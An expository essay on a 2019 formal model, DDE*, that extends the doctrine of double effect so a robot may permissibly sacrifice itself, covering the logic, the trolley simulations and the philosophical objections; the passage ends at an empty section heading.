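# A formal model of self-sacrifice for robots: Govindarajulu and colleagues' extension of the doctrine of double effect

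## The doctrine of double effect and its first formal version

*Beyond the Doctrine of Double Effect: A Formal Model of True Self-sacrifice* is a book chapter by Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, Selmer Bringsjord, Rikhiya Ghosh and Matthew Peveler, published by Springer in 2019. It proposes a rule by which a robot could judge whether an act with both very good and very bad effects is permissible. The rule builds on an old principle of moral philosophy, the doctrine of double effect (DDE), which holds that a harm may be permissible as an unintended side effect of a sufficiently good act, but not as a means to the good. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) had already expressed the doctrine in a logic that a computer can reason with, in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*. But the doctrine "cannot account for instances of self-sacrifice", as Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019)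 write in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, so the chapter adds an exception for harm that the agent knows will fall only on itself. The exception is part of one condition of the 2017 version, and the new rule is otherwise mostly the same as the old one.

### The doctrine and why one might want it in a robot

Philosophers usually credit the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that killing an attacker can be lawful if the defender's intention is to save his own life and he uses no more force than he needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives two traditional statements of the later principle, one from the New Catholic Encyclopedia and one that Joseph Mangan published in 1949. They come to nearly the same four conditions:

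1. The act itself is good, or at least morally neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The good effect does not come about by way of the bad one.
4. The good is weighty enough to justify putting up with the harm.

The New Catholic Encyclopedia adds that an agent who could get the good effect without the bad one should do so.

Two well-known cases illustrate the conditions. A runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track. In the switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case (in some versions there is no bridge, only a bystander within reach), the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone into its path. Many people think it is permissible to turn the switch but wrong to push, although one person dies and five live either way. The doctrine offers an explanation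 based on its third condition, which pushing violates because the pushed person's body stops the trolley. Turning the switch does not violate it, because the death on the side track does nothing to save the five, who would be just as safe if that track were empty.

In their 2019 chapter, Govindarajulu and colleagues give three reasons for building this principle into robots. First, ordinary people's judgments seem to follow it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite a large experiment by Marc Hauser and colleagues in which participants' choices fitted the doctrine regardless of their ethical views. Second, many legal systems use it, and criminal law generally looks for a malicious intention. Criminal negligence fits less easily, though Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest in a footnote that it may involve something like a milder form of intention. Third, the doctrine combines consequentialist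 theories, which judge acts by their results, with deontological theories, which hold to fixed duties and prohibitions. It requires weighing good against harm, but it also forbids certain acts regardless of how the weighing comes out.

### A logic for what agents know and intend

Formalizing a condition about what an agent intends requires a language that can express intentions. The formal version uses the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC), which has two layers.

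The lower layer is the event calculus, a standard way of describing change in ordinary logic. Its basic items are fluents, conditions that can hold at one time and not at another. For example, $dead(P_1)$ is a fluent, and $Holds(dead(P_1), 5)$ means that person $P_1$ is dead at time 5. Events, including agents' actions, start some fluents and end others.

The upper layer adds operators for states of mind and for duties. Most of them take an agent, a time and a statement. For example, $\mathbf{K}(a,t,\phi)$ means that agent $a$ knows at time $t$ that $\phi$, and $\mathbf{B}$ and $\mathbf{I}$ express belief and intention in the same way. The statement $\phi$ can contain further operators, so the language can express what one agent believes about another's intentions. The obligation operator takes a second statement, so $\mathbf{O}(a,t,\phi,\chi)$ means that at time $t$, if $\phi$ is the case,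 $a$ ought to bring about $\chi$. The condition $\phi$ is part of the duty because simpler logics of "ought", which lack it, lead to contradictions.

Why not treat "knows" as one more ordinary predicate, like "owns"? The 2017 paper answers with a small murder mystery. Suppose that three things are true:

1. Agent $a$ knows that the owner of the knife is the killer.
2. Agent $a$ does not know that Moe is the killer.
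3. Moe is the owner of the knife.

These premises can all be true together, since $a$ has not found out whose knife it is. But in ordinary first-order logic, we can replace a name with another name for the same thing wherever it occurs. Replacing "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" in line 1 gives the statement that $a$ knows that Moe is the killer, which contradicts line 2. Three true premises therefore lead to a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that any act is permissible.

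Berreby and colleagues, and then Pereira and Saptawijaya, had already used logic programming to build versions of the doctrine that run on a computer, so the 2017 paper was not the first implementation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's main objection is that both earlier systems are extensional, meaning that they allow equivalent expressions to be swapped everywhere, and that such systems can quickly become inconsistent when they deal with knowledge and intention. Their own theorem prover, ShadowProver, blocks the swap with a method they call shadowing. Before it passes a problem to an ordinary first-order prover, it replaces each formula that begins with an operator with a single opaque symbol, so the ordinary prover cannot substitute anything inside it. ShadowProver alternates between these calls and the special rules for the operators. Govindarajulu and colleagues explain that one could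 instead encode the whole proof system in first-order logic, which is accurate but can be slow.

### The conditions, informal and formal

The 2017 paper states the doctrine twice, in English as conditions C1 to C5 and in DCEC as F1 to F4. In the formal version, $\Gamma$ is the background, which consists of everything written down about the situation, the laws of motion and the agent's state of mind. A utility function $\mu$ gives each fluent a number at each time, positive for good and negative for bad. Ending a bad fluent counts as a good effect, and ending a good one counts as a bad effect. The horizon $H$ is the last moment whose effects count.

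| Informal condition | Formal counterpart |
|---|---|
| C1: the act is not forbidden | F1: $\Gamma$ does not entail a duty to refrain from the act |
| C2: the net good is greater than some positive amount $\gamma$ | F2: the summed utility of the act's effects up to $H$ is greater than $\gamma$ |
| C3a: the agent intends only good effects | F3a: $\Gamma$ entails that the agent intends at least one good effect, and F2 still holds without the other good effects |
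| C3b: the agent intends no bad effect | F3b: $\Gamma$ does not entail, of any bad effect, that the agent intends it |
| C4: no bad effect is a means to a good one | F4: $\Gamma$ entails, for each bad and each good effect, that the bad one is not a means to the good one |
| C5: if there are bad effects, the agent would rather be in a different situation and not have to act | none |

C1 to C4 follow the traditional four conditions closely, with C3 split in two and the order changed. In symbols, F1 should read

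$$\Gamma \not\vdash \mathbf{O}(a,t,\sigma,\neg happens(action(a,\alpha),t)),$$

that is, nobody can prove from $\Gamma$ that in situation $\sigma$ agent $a$ ought not to do $\alpha$. The preprint has one more negation sign, in front of the $\mathbf{O}$. Taken literally, that would disqualify every act that the agent provably has no duty to avoid, which is the reverse of the authors' own gloss ("not forbidden"), so the extra sign is almost certainly a slip. F2 is

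$$\Gamma \vdash \sum_{y=t+1}^{H}\Big(\sum_{f\in\alpha_I}\mu(f,y)-\sum_{f\in\alpha_T}\mu(f,y)\Big)>\gamma,$$

where $\alpha_I$ is the set of fluents that the act starts and $\alpha_T$ the set that it ends.

F1, the clause on prohibition, and F3b, the clause on intention, require only that something bad cannot be proved, so an agent passes them if the background $\Gamma$ contains nothing about its duties and intentions. But F4 requires a proof that the harm is not a means, so leaving information out of $\Gamma$ can make it harder to pass.

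Govindarajulu and Bringsjord took C5 from a 1988 paper by Haig Khatchadourian and believed that no rigorous treatment before theirs had discussed it. They left it unformalized because it concerns what an agent would do in a different situation, and such counterfactuals are hard to compute with. A few months later, *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) split C5 into a desire that the situation be different and a belief that in a different situation the agent would not do the act. Their system derived the desire in about 0.8 seconds and the belief in about 8.4, from premises that already included the common knowledge that agents outside a dilemma choose acts with only good effects. They call their formula for the desire a first formulation. The 2019 chapter also leaves C5 out, because standard treatments of the doctrine usually exclude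 it.

None of the formal conditions F1 to F4 involves comparing the act with less harmful alternatives, although the traditional statement requires the agent to prefer them. An agent could therefore satisfy all four conditions even when a harmless alternative was available.

### When is a harm a means?

Most of the difficulty lies in F4. The event calculus can express that one thing happened before another, but not that one effect is a means to another. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord add a way to express this, which can be called the deletion test. They list every object named in the description of the bad effect, remove from the background every formula that mentions any of those objects, and check whether the good effect still follows. If it does, the harm was a side effect. If the remaining formulas imply that the good effect fails to occur, the harm was a means.

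In the event calculus, unlike in ordinary deduction, removing premises can yield a new conclusion. This is because reasoning in the event calculus assumes that nothing happens beyond what the background lists and implies. For example, if one removes the obstacle from the description of a track, it follows that the trolley rolls on.

The formula for the test seems to contain another slip. The paper uses $\otimes(\Gamma,\theta)$ for the formulas in $\Gamma$ that mention none of the objects in $\theta$, which are the ones that should remain after the deletion. But the printed definition uses $\Gamma - \otimes(\Gamma,\theta)$, which would keep the formulas about the victim and delete all the others. The paper's explanation in words gives the sensible version.

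The authors call the definition "far from perfect" but good enough for a first cut. They worry about effects that share an object. If a lifeguard pulls a swimmer out of the water and bruises her arm, the bruise is a side effect, but its description names the swimmer. Removing every formula about her makes it impossible to derive the rescue, so the test would count the bruise as a means. The test can also give opposite results for two logically equivalent descriptions of the same scene, depending on how the modeler divides the information into formulas. If a single formula stated both that the side track joins the main track and that $P_3$ is standing on the side track, deleting $P_3$ would also delete the junction, and the test would count turning the switch as using $P_3$.

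### Two trolleys

The authors tested the conditions on two trolley problems from the experiments of Hauser and colleagues, with two people in danger instead of five. The trolley starts on track 1 at time 0 and moves one position per time step. $P_1$ is at position 4 and $P_2$ at position 5, so they die one after the other if nobody acts. In the first simulation, the agent can switch the trolley at position 3 onto track 2, where $P_3$ is standing. In the second, there is no switch, but the agent can push $P_3$ onto track 1 at position 3, which stops the trolley and kills $P_3$. A death has utility −1, everything else has utility 0, and the threshold $\gamma$ is 0.5.

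F1 holds in both simulations because nothing in the background forbids either act. As printed, F2 sums only the fluents that the act itself starts or ends. Neither act ends anybody's death, because $P_1$ and $P_2$ are still alive when the agent moves, so the sum would include only the death of $P_3$ and both acts would fail F2. But Govindarajulu and colleagues report that the simulations differ only in F4, so they must be comparing each act with doing nothing (they did run both simulations with and without the act). Inaction leads to two deaths, with a utility of −2, and either act leads to one, with a utility of −1, so the gain is +1, which exceeds the required 0.5. F2 actually adds up utilities moment by moment, so the gain grows with the time horizon, but it has the same sign for both acts.

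For the intention clauses, Govindarajulu and colleagues wrote into the background that the agent ought to save both $P_1$ and $P_2$. Under a rule of DCEC, an agent intends to fulfil a duty if it has the duty, believes that it has it, and believes that the duty applies in the situation. So the agent provably intends that neither $P_1$ nor $P_2$ die, which gives F3a. The proviso about other good effects matters because, if the agent had intended to save only $P_1$, with the rescue of $P_2$ as a welcome extra, the intended good would be one life saved against one lost, a gain of 0, and the act would fail. F3b holds because nothing in the background implies that the agent intends $P_3$ to die. Govindarajulu and colleagues concede that an agent should ideally work out its duty from more basic premises, but they stipulated it to match the experiments, in which people are told to save the pair.

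Only F4 remains. The bad effect is the death of $P_3$, so the test removes every formula that mentions $P_3$. In the switch simulation, the trolley still turns onto track 2, which is now empty, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ still live, so the harm was a side effect and the act passes. In the push simulation, removing $P_3$ leaves nobody at position 3 to stop the trolley, which rolls on to positions 4 and 5 and kills $P_1$ and $P_2$. Because the good effect is lost without $P_3$, the harm was a means and the push fails.

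| | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in the background | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the act | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the act | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| F4 | holds (0.49 s) | fails (0.055 s) |

Checking F1, F3a and F3b took another 0.57 seconds in total for the two simulations. So a machine can quickly apply the conditions to a scene of about forty formulas and reach the verdicts most people reach. The evidence is modest, because the simulations cover only two of the 19 cases in the original experiments, and the utilities, the threshold and the duty were all set by hand.

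The push fails on F4 alone, which matters for cases that are harder for the doctrine than these two. In those cases, harm does seem to serve as a means, yet most philosophers and most participants in experiments find the act permissible. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed a doctrine of triple effect for them, under which such an act may be permissible as long as the agent does not intend the harm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord remark that their version of DDE subsumes Kamm's doctrine "through condition C4", without explaining how. The natural reading is that dropping C4 and keeping the clauses on intention gives triple effect. But in the simulation, the background contains no intention to kill $P_3$, so without F4 the formal system would permit pushing a bystander in front of the trolley. Any exception to F4 therefore has to be narrow.

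## How the extended rule permits self-sacrifice

The extended rule adds an exception to the ban on using harm as a means. The ban holds "unless *a* knows that the bad effects are confined to only *a* itself", where *a* is the agent. This wording comes from Govindarajulu and colleagues' December 2019 paper on theorem proving, which restates the chapter's rule in English and calls it DDE*. The extension is nearly as old as the first formal version. The researchers' laboratory, the RAIR Lab (2022) at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, lists it first as a paper for a 2017 conference on robot ethics and then as the 2019 chapter.

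### What changes in each clause

| Clause | DDE | DDE* |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | The act is not forbidden | When it acts, the agent believes that the act is not forbidden |
| C2 | The net good is greater than $\gamma$ | When it acts, the agent believes that the net good is greater than $\gamma$ |
| C3a | The agent intends only the good effects | The same, at the time of the act |
| C3b | The agent intends none of the bad effects | The same, at the time of the act |
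| C4 | No bad effect is a means to a good one | The same, unless the agent knows that the bad effects fall only on itself |
| C5 | If there are bad effects, the agent would rather not be in the situation | The same |

The new wording of C1 and C2 is easy to overlook next to the exception, but it changes which agents pass. The most direct translation of the new C1 into DCEC would be

$$\Gamma \vdash \mathbf{B}\big(a,t,\neg\mathbf{O}(a,t,\sigma,\neg happens(action(a,\alpha),t))\big).$$

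A robot with no information about its duties passed the 2017 condition F1, but it fails under this translation because the background $\Gamma$ must imply that the robot believes the act is allowed.

Whether an act satisfies the new C2 depends on the results the agent expects. Suppose a robot jumps in front of a trolley to save two people, but the robot is too light to stop the trolley, which kills them anyway. The jump has made the outcome worse because the robot is destroyed too, yet it satisfies C2 if the robot believed it would work. That seems right for a rule about choices, since an agent can only choose based on what it believes. But C2 does not require the belief to be reasonable.

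The inference rules for belief make the conditions even easier to meet. Under the rules in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's paper on counterfactuals, an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs and keeps every belief at all later times. Suppose a robot believes at noon that the side track will be empty at one o'clock, but at one o'clock it sees somebody there. It now holds contradictory beliefs. Since anything follows from a contradiction, it also believes that whatever it is about to do is allowed and will do more good than harm. To prevent this, the logic would need some way for agents to give up beliefs.

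The restatement keeps C5, although the chapter itself leaves it out. The omission matters more for self-sacrifice than for the ordinary trolley cases. Without C5, the rule doesn't exclude an agent that is glad of the chance to be destroyed, provided that it does not intend its destruction. According to a note in the chapter, a full formal version would require the agent to have certain emotions and to lack others, such as *delectatio morosa*, an old theological term for taking pleasure in the thought of something evil. This requirement could also exclude such an agent. Govindarajulu and colleagues were working on such conditions, using a theory of emotion that Ghosh had expressed in the same family of logics.

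### Knowing that the victim is oneself

In a hypothetical rail yard, robots hang from clamps above the tracks, and any robot can open any clamp by radio. A trolley is heading for two people. One robot works out that if it opens unit 7's clamp, unit 7 will fall in front of the trolley and stop it. It also knows that the trolley will destroy unit 7 and harm nobody else. But the robot does not know that it is itself unit 7. As far as it can tell, it is about to drop another robot onto the track, much like the person who pushes a bystander in the footbridge case.

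The robot knows that all the harm will fall on a particular machine, but it doesn't realize that it is that machine. If this knowledge were enough for the exception, DDE* would permit the robot to do something it believes will sacrifice somebody else. The robot lacks a de se belief, which is a belief about oneself as oneself, such as "the trolley will hit me".

The philosopher John Perry told a well-known story about such beliefs in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him that he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap, until Perry realized that the torn sack was in his own cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and he was that shopper, but he dealt with the sack only once he believed "I am making a mess".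 A fuller description of the shopper would not have helped, because Perry could have seen himself in a mirror at the end of the aisle and, without recognizing himself, kept looking for the man he saw.

In DCEC, "the robot knows that only unit 7 will suffer" and "the robot is unit 7" do not together imply that the robot knows that only it will suffer. DCEC already blocks this inference for the same reason that it blocks the one about Moe and the knife. But the logic also needs a way to express that a robot does know that only it will suffer. Writing the agent's ordinary name inside the knowledge operator is not enough, because a robot can know what will happen to $a$ without knowing that it is $a$.

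Govindarajulu and colleagues therefore include de se attitudes among the four things that a logic for DDE* must be able to express. (The others are several kinds of attitude, attitudes tied to particular times, and quantifiers such as "every" and "some".) The exception needs a term for the agent as it thinks of itself. If $a^*$ is that term, one could write the exception as

$$\Gamma \vdash \mathbf{K}\big(a,t,\forall f\,(BadEffect(f,\alpha)\rightarrow HarmsOnly(f,a^*))\big).$$

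That is, the background implies that the agent knows that every bad effect of the act $\alpha$ harms only the agent itself. *BadEffect* and *HarmsOnly* are placeholders, because the published grammar of DCEC has no symbol for whom an effect harms. The grammar contains an $a^*$ for the agent who has to carry out a duty, and the star presumably marks self-reference. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* also describes a version of the logic, DCEC\*, with special facilities for self-referential statements.

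Names also cause trouble in the deletion test. The basic form of the test assumes that nothing in the scene has two names. The agent's name in the trolley simulations is $I$, so if the background also contained the name $unit_7$, the test would treat $I$ and $unit_7$ as two different things. For backgrounds without this assumption, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give a second form of the test, which deletes every formula containing a term that provably refers to one of the objects in question. A modeler can then add $I = unit_7$ to the background, and the test will treat the destruction of unit 7 as harm to the agent. The agent may still not know that it is unit 7.

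### Why belief is not enough

The exception requires knowledge, whereas C1 and C2 require only belief. One of DCEC's rules lets us infer $\phi$ from "the agent knows that $\phi$", so an agent cannot know something false, but DCEC has no such rule for belief.

Suppose a robot jumps in front of a trolley to save two people, convinced that nobody else will be harmed. In fact, an engineer asleep inside the trolley dies in the crash. The act passes C2 because the robot expected one death, its own, to prevent two, even though the engineer died as well. But the act fails C4, because the exception applies only if the robot knows that the harm will fall on itself alone, and it could not know this when it was false.

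The requirement has some merit, because the exception lifts a prohibition that otherwise protects people, and if an agent is wrong about who will be harmed, someone else suffers the harm. But the robot could not have noticed any difference between this jump and a permissible one, so the requirement gives it no guidance when it chooses.

The effect of requiring knowledge also depends on who writes the background, $\Gamma$. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord allow it to consist of whatever the agent knows about the world. A robot that writes its own $\Gamma$ will enter its firm but false conviction as knowledge, and the rule will then yield the false conclusion that nobody else is in danger. Requiring knowledge makes a difference only if the person who checks the act has better information than the robot. The 2017 version at least allows such a check, because its definition of compliance lies outside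 the language in which the agent's own beliefs are written. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede the drawback that an act can then comply with the doctrine without the agent knowing it.

### Jumping in front of the trolley

The restatement contains no worked case, but its clauses are easy to apply to the 2017 trolley scene with the agent in the bystander's place. In this version there is no switch, but the agent can jump onto track 1 in front of $P_1$ and $P_2$, where the collision will destroy the agent and stop the trolley.

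This example assumes a background stating that the agent believes the jump is not forbidden, so C1 holds. If the robot's designers had given it an absolute duty to preserve itself, and it believed it had this duty, the jump would fail C1 and the exception would be irrelevant. The jump gains +1, as the push did, which exceeds the threshold of 0.5, so C2 holds if the agent believes this. The agent intends to save the pair, as it did in 2017, and nothing in the background implies that it intends to die. Whether someone who jumps in front of a trolley can avoid intending their own death is a separate, disputed question.

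The remaining condition is C4. The bad effect is $dead(I)$, so the deletion test removes every formula that mentions $I$, including the one that records the jump. Without the jump, the trolley rolls on and kills both people. The agent's death therefore counts as a means, and DDE forbids the jump. DDE* permits the jump if the agent knows that it alone will be harmed.

The result depends on how much the agent's destruction counts. The 2017 simulations give a utility of −1 to the death of any agent, human or not, so losing a robot is as bad as losing a person. If the robot's destruction instead has utility $-v$, the gain from saving two people is $2-v$, and the jump passes C2 if $v$ is below 1.5. If $v$ is 0, the destruction is not a bad effect, C4 has nothing to apply to, and the original doctrine already permits the jump. The exception is therefore needed only for robots whose destruction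 has negative utility.

With only one person on the track, the gain is $1-v$, and the rule permits the jump only if $v$ is below 0.5. The rule therefore forbids an agent that counts as much as a person from dying to save one other person. It would also forbid a soldier from dying to save a single comrade, which many people would call heroic. The exception doesn't help in these cases because it changes only C4, and the acts fail C2.

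### Diverting the trolley onto oneself

In a version with the switch restored, the agent stands at position 3 on track 2 and has a remote control that can divert the trolley from track 1. If it uses the control, the trolley will destroy the agent, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ will live. As in the ordinary switch case, the death is a side effect, so the original DDE should permit the act without any exception.

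The formal test gives the opposite answer. The bad effect is again $dead(I)$, so the test removes every formula that mentions $I$. In DCEC an action is always the action of a particular agent, and the formula for this one is

$$happens(action(I,switch(trolley,track_1,track_2)),t).$$

The action that diverts the trolley mentions $I$, so the test deletes it. Without that action, the trolley stays on track 1 and kills $P_1$ and $P_2$. The agent's death therefore counts as a means, and the act fails F4.

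The published definitions explain why the test worked for the two cases in the 2017 simulations. The formula for pushing $P_3$ contains $P_3$, because $P_3$ is what the agent pushes, but the formula for turning the switch does not. Deleting $P_3$ therefore removes the push and keeps the switch, which lets the test distinguish the two acts. But an agent's own name appears in the formula for everything it does, whether or not it uses its own body.

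Leaving the act out of the background does not help, because the background would then no longer imply that anyone is saved, and there would be no good effect to test. Keeping the act but deleting everything else about the agent gives the right answer for the switch, because the trolley turns onto track 2 and the two people live. But it gives the wrong answer for the jump. If the laws of motion apply to agents in general and do not mention $I$ by name, the recorded jump still puts a body on the track, and the trolley still stops. The agent's death would then count as a side effect, and DDE would permit the jump too.

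A better repair is to give the agent's body its own name, such as $body_7$. Jumping then means throwing $body_7$ onto the track, while turning the switch does not involve $body_7$. Deleting $body_7$ removes the jump but keeps the switch, so the test gives the right result in both cases. The drawback is that the test must treat the agent and its body as two different things, while the exception requires the agent to know that harm to $body_7$ is harm to itself.

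DDE* permits the agent to divert the trolley onto itself because the exception applies to any harm the agent knows to be its own. The fault in the test therefore goes unnoticed as long as the agent is the only victim.

### When somebody else is harmed

The fault reappears when there is a second victim. Suppose five people are on track 1, and the agent and $P_3$ are both on track 2. Diverting the trolley saves five people and kills two, a gain of +3, and both deaths are side effects in the ordinary sense. But the agent's death counts as a means under the unrepaired test, and the exception does not apply because $P_3$ also dies, so DDE* forbids the act. If the agent first stepped off the track, leaving $P_3$ there alone, DDE* would permit diverting the trolley. The extra death cannot explain the difference, since the gain is far above the threshold in both cases.

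Even with a perfect test for means, the wording of the exception would cause a similar problem. It requires "the bad effects", apparently all of them, to fall on the agent. Suppose the agent jumps and stops the trolley, but a piece of debris breaks a bystander's arm (utility −0.2). The gain is still 0.8. DDE would tolerate the broken arm as a side effect, and DDE* would tolerate the agent's destruction as a means if it were the only harm. Together, the two harms make the act impermissible. A narrower exception could require only that harms that serve as a means fall on the agent alone. It would permit the jump despite the debris and still forbid the agent to drag a bystander onto the track with it. This looks closer to the purpose of the exception than the current wording.

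Read strictly, the clause would also exclude much ordinary self-sacrifice, because people who die for others usually leave behind someone who grieves, and a robot usually has an owner who would bear the loss. This does not come up in the 2017 simulations, because only deaths have a utility. A more realistic utility function would have to leave out such harms, or the exception would hardly ever apply.

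The exception also does not apply when the agent is unsure who the victim will be. Suppose a robot in the rail yard can send a command that opens the clamp nearest to the trolley, and it knows that this clamp is either its own or unit 4's. The clamp is in fact its own. The command would harm only the robot, which might be willing to be harmed, but DDE* forbids the command because the robot does not know that unit 4 is safe. This seems right, since the robot is prepared to let unit 4 be the victim.

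The case of a robot that is 99 percent sure is harder. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their 2017 formalization cannot handle uncertainty, so the modeler has to decide whether 99 percent counts as knowledge. If it does not, the exception will rarely apply outside a simulation, because a trolley that hits an obstacle can always derail and injure somebody. If it does, about ninety-nine of a hundred robots that jump on the same evidence act permissibly, and the other does not because its belief is false.

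## Is a separate rule needed? Philosophical arguments and experiments

Govindarajulu and colleagues added their exception because they think the original doctrine cannot permit self-sacrifice. Many defenders of the doctrine would disagree. One of their standard examples is a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade. On their account, he intends to shield his comrades and merely foresees that he will die, whereas a person who commits suicide intends to die. The soldier's body absorbs the explosion, and his death adds nothing to the protection. If he survived, his plan would have worked just as well. If this is right, the doctrine already permits what he does, and DDE* is unnecessary.

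### The shoved soldier

The philosopher Shelly Kagan, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, argues that if somebody else shoved the soldier onto the grenade, we would certainly say that person intended the harm, even if he only wanted to save the others. The soldier's body shields the others in the same way whether he jumps or somebody shoves him. So the soldier who jumps also intends the harm to himself, though only as a means.

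The traditional reply also excuses acts that the doctrine's traditional defenders want it to condemn. One could equally say that a woman who kills herself intends only to end her suffering, or that a man who kills a suspected plotter intends only his own safety.

A defender might doubt Kagan's starting point, because experiments by Joshua Knobe suggest that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. We may say the shover intended the harm because we think the shove was wrong. But the same bias would make us reluctant to say that a hero intended harm, so ordinary usage is weak evidence for either side.

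The problem of closeness, as philosophers call it, underlies this dispute. Some harms are so close to an agent's means that it is hard to say whether the agent intends or only foresees them. In the footbridge case, the person who pushes needs the victim's body on the track but doesn't need the victim to die. If we count as intended only what the plan strictly requires, he doesn't intend the death, and the doctrine no longer yields its best-known verdict, that pushing is wrong.

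Warren Quinn avoided the problem by distinguishing direct from indirect agency. In direct agency, harm comes to people because the agent deliberately involves them in something, and their involvement serves the agent's purpose. The harm itself need not be useful. In indirect agency, the agent either intends no such involvement or intends one that does not contribute to the harm. Pushing somebody off the footbridge is direct agency, while turning the switch is indirect. The soldier's jump is also direct agency, because he involves himself. Quinn thought that direct agency requires a larger benefit to justify it than indirect agency does, but that it is not always wrong.

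The deletion test makes nearly the same distinction, because it checks whether the plan requires the person, not whether it requires the harm. The formal doctrine therefore forbids the soldier's jump, which the traditional reading permits.

Most people think jumping is permissible and pushing is not, but neither reading of the doctrine gives both verdicts. If only the death itself counts as the bad effect that must not be a means, the doctrine permits both acts, and if the use of the victim's body also counts, it forbids both. The acts differ in who the victim is, which the conditions on means and intentions do not cover. This is a good argument for an additional rule, whatever one thinks of the wording of DDE*.

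The doctrine's defenders could still appeal to its first condition and say that pushing someone off a bridge is an assault, and therefore wrong in itself. The narrow reading would then be enough, without an exception. But then the ban on assault would explain the footbridge verdict, rather than the distinction between means and side effects. Critics of double effect likewise argue more generally that the principles that apply to a case, once stated, provide all the justification.

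An exception only for harm to the agent may also be too narrow. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life harms the patient as a means. DDE* forbids the operation because the surgeon is not the one harmed. An exception for harm the victim has consented to would cover both the surgeon and the soldier but still exclude the push.

### Can an agent use its death without intending it?

Kagan's conclusion is also a problem for DDE*. The exception changes only C4, the ban on harm as a means. As Govindarajulu and colleagues state the rule, C3b still requires that the agent intend none of the bad effects. If an agent that uses its own death as a means thereby intends it, the jump passes C4 because of the exception but fails C3b. The exception would then make no difference in the cases for which they designed it.

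The formal model avoids this result because the logic of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord derives intentions from duties. The simpler logic in the 2019 restatement derives goals from duties in much the same way. Neither logic has a rule that an agent intends whatever means it believes it needs for an end it intends. So nothing implies that the jumping agent intends to die, and F3b is satisfied, as it was for the push in the 2017 paper.

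Frances Kamm, who proposed the doctrine of triple effect, gives some philosophical support for separating the two. She argued in a 2000 paper that a rational agent need not intend the means to its end. But the model's logic goes much further, because an agent in it never comes to intend a means by working out that it needs one. The agent in the push simulation intends that $P_1$ and $P_2$ live, but no rule derives an intention to push from that. Under this logic, someone who planned a murder to collect an inheritance would intend only the inheritance, unless the modeler wrote the intention to kill into the background. This is a gap in the model's account of intention, even though the account happens to give the right answer for self-sacrifice.

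What follows from filling the gap depends on the rule one adds. The most obvious candidate uses Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's own operator for means, $\rhd$:

$$\mathbf{I}(a,t,\psi),\ \mathbf{B}(a,t,\rhd(\phi,\psi))\ \vdash\ \mathbf{I}(a,t,\phi).$$

That is, an agent that intends $\psi$ and believes that $\phi$ is a means to $\psi$ also intends $\phi$. If $\phi$ is the agent's death and $\psi$ is the survival of the pair, the agent intends to die, so C3b forbids the jump.

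Under a weaker rule, the agent would intend only what the plan causally requires, which is the agent's body on the track. Being on the track is not itself a bad effect in the 2017 simulations, so both the jump and the push satisfy C3b, but C4 still forbids the push. DDE* would then combine a narrow notion of intention in C3b with a broad notion of means in C4. This gives the right verdicts, although under C3b, the person who shoves the soldier would not count as intending the harm.

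Another repair would be to accept Kagan's point and have C3b forbid the agent only from intending a bad effect as an end. C4 would then cover harms intended as means. The soldier would pass, since he does not want to die for its own sake, but someone who used the rescue as an opportunity for suicide would fail. The logic would need a way to mark which intentions are ends. This repair seems cleaner because it avoids deciding how close a harm must be to a means before the agent counts as intending it.

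### Is harm to oneself morally different?

A consistent exception still needs a justification. Bahník, Efendic and Vranka (2021), in *Sacrificing Oneself or Another*, point out that stabbing oneself is hard to regard as morally equivalent to stabbing someone else. Michael Slote discussed this self-other asymmetry in 1984, and Theodore Sider took it up in a 1993 paper on self-sacrifice. Consent probably explains part of it, since an agent that knowingly harms itself has agreed to the harm, while the person on the footbridge has not. Judith Jarvis Thomson similarly argues that, in the switch case, even a bystander who would gladly die for five strangers cannot assume that the workman on the side track would do the same.

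The asymmetry permits more self-sacrifice than DDE* does, though. If people may discount their own pleasures and pains, someone may die to save a single stranger, which C2 forbids when the two lives have equal value.

Smilansky (2021), in *A Puzzle about Self-Sacrificing Altruism*, also thinks that dying for one stranger is usually a mistake, but for a different reason. By giving up her life, the rescuer becomes a moral hero, so the world loses somebody more valuable than the ordinary person she saves. Smilansky concludes that a woman who has once risked her life for a drowning child should take special care not to do it again, and admits that this seems absurd at first. He rejects the objection that heroism itself adds value to the world, because it assumes that the sacrifice was right, which is the point in dispute.

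A simpler objection starts from Smilansky's assumption that most of the hero's extra value arises with the act. If so, a rescuer who stays on the shore never acquires that value, so staying does not preserve it. Even if we accept Smilansky's argument, it has little effect on the trolley example, where the jump remains permissible unless the hero's life is worth at least one and a half ordinary lives.

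Some philosophers hold that people have a duty to preserve themselves. Bahník and colleagues note that in the Kantian tradition this duty concerns one's moral life more than one's biological life, so it forbids "self-murder" but allows self-sacrifice in some situations. DDE* can represent such a duty under C1 if someone can specify those situations.

Thomson is suspicious of extreme altruism for another reason. As Di Nucci reports in *Self-Sacrifice and the Trolley Problem*, she thinks that a willingness to die simply because five strangers would live is "a sign of a serious moral defect". She imagines a man who learns that five strangers need his organs and immediately volunteers, and adds that no reputable surgeon would operate. DDE* can permit the man to volunteer, since he is the only one harmed, but it forbids the surgeon to accept, since the surgeon would be using someone else's death.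 It doesn't capture Thomson's complaint about the man himself, but that complaint is about his character, and a permissible act can still reveal bad character.

### What people think of jumping and pushing

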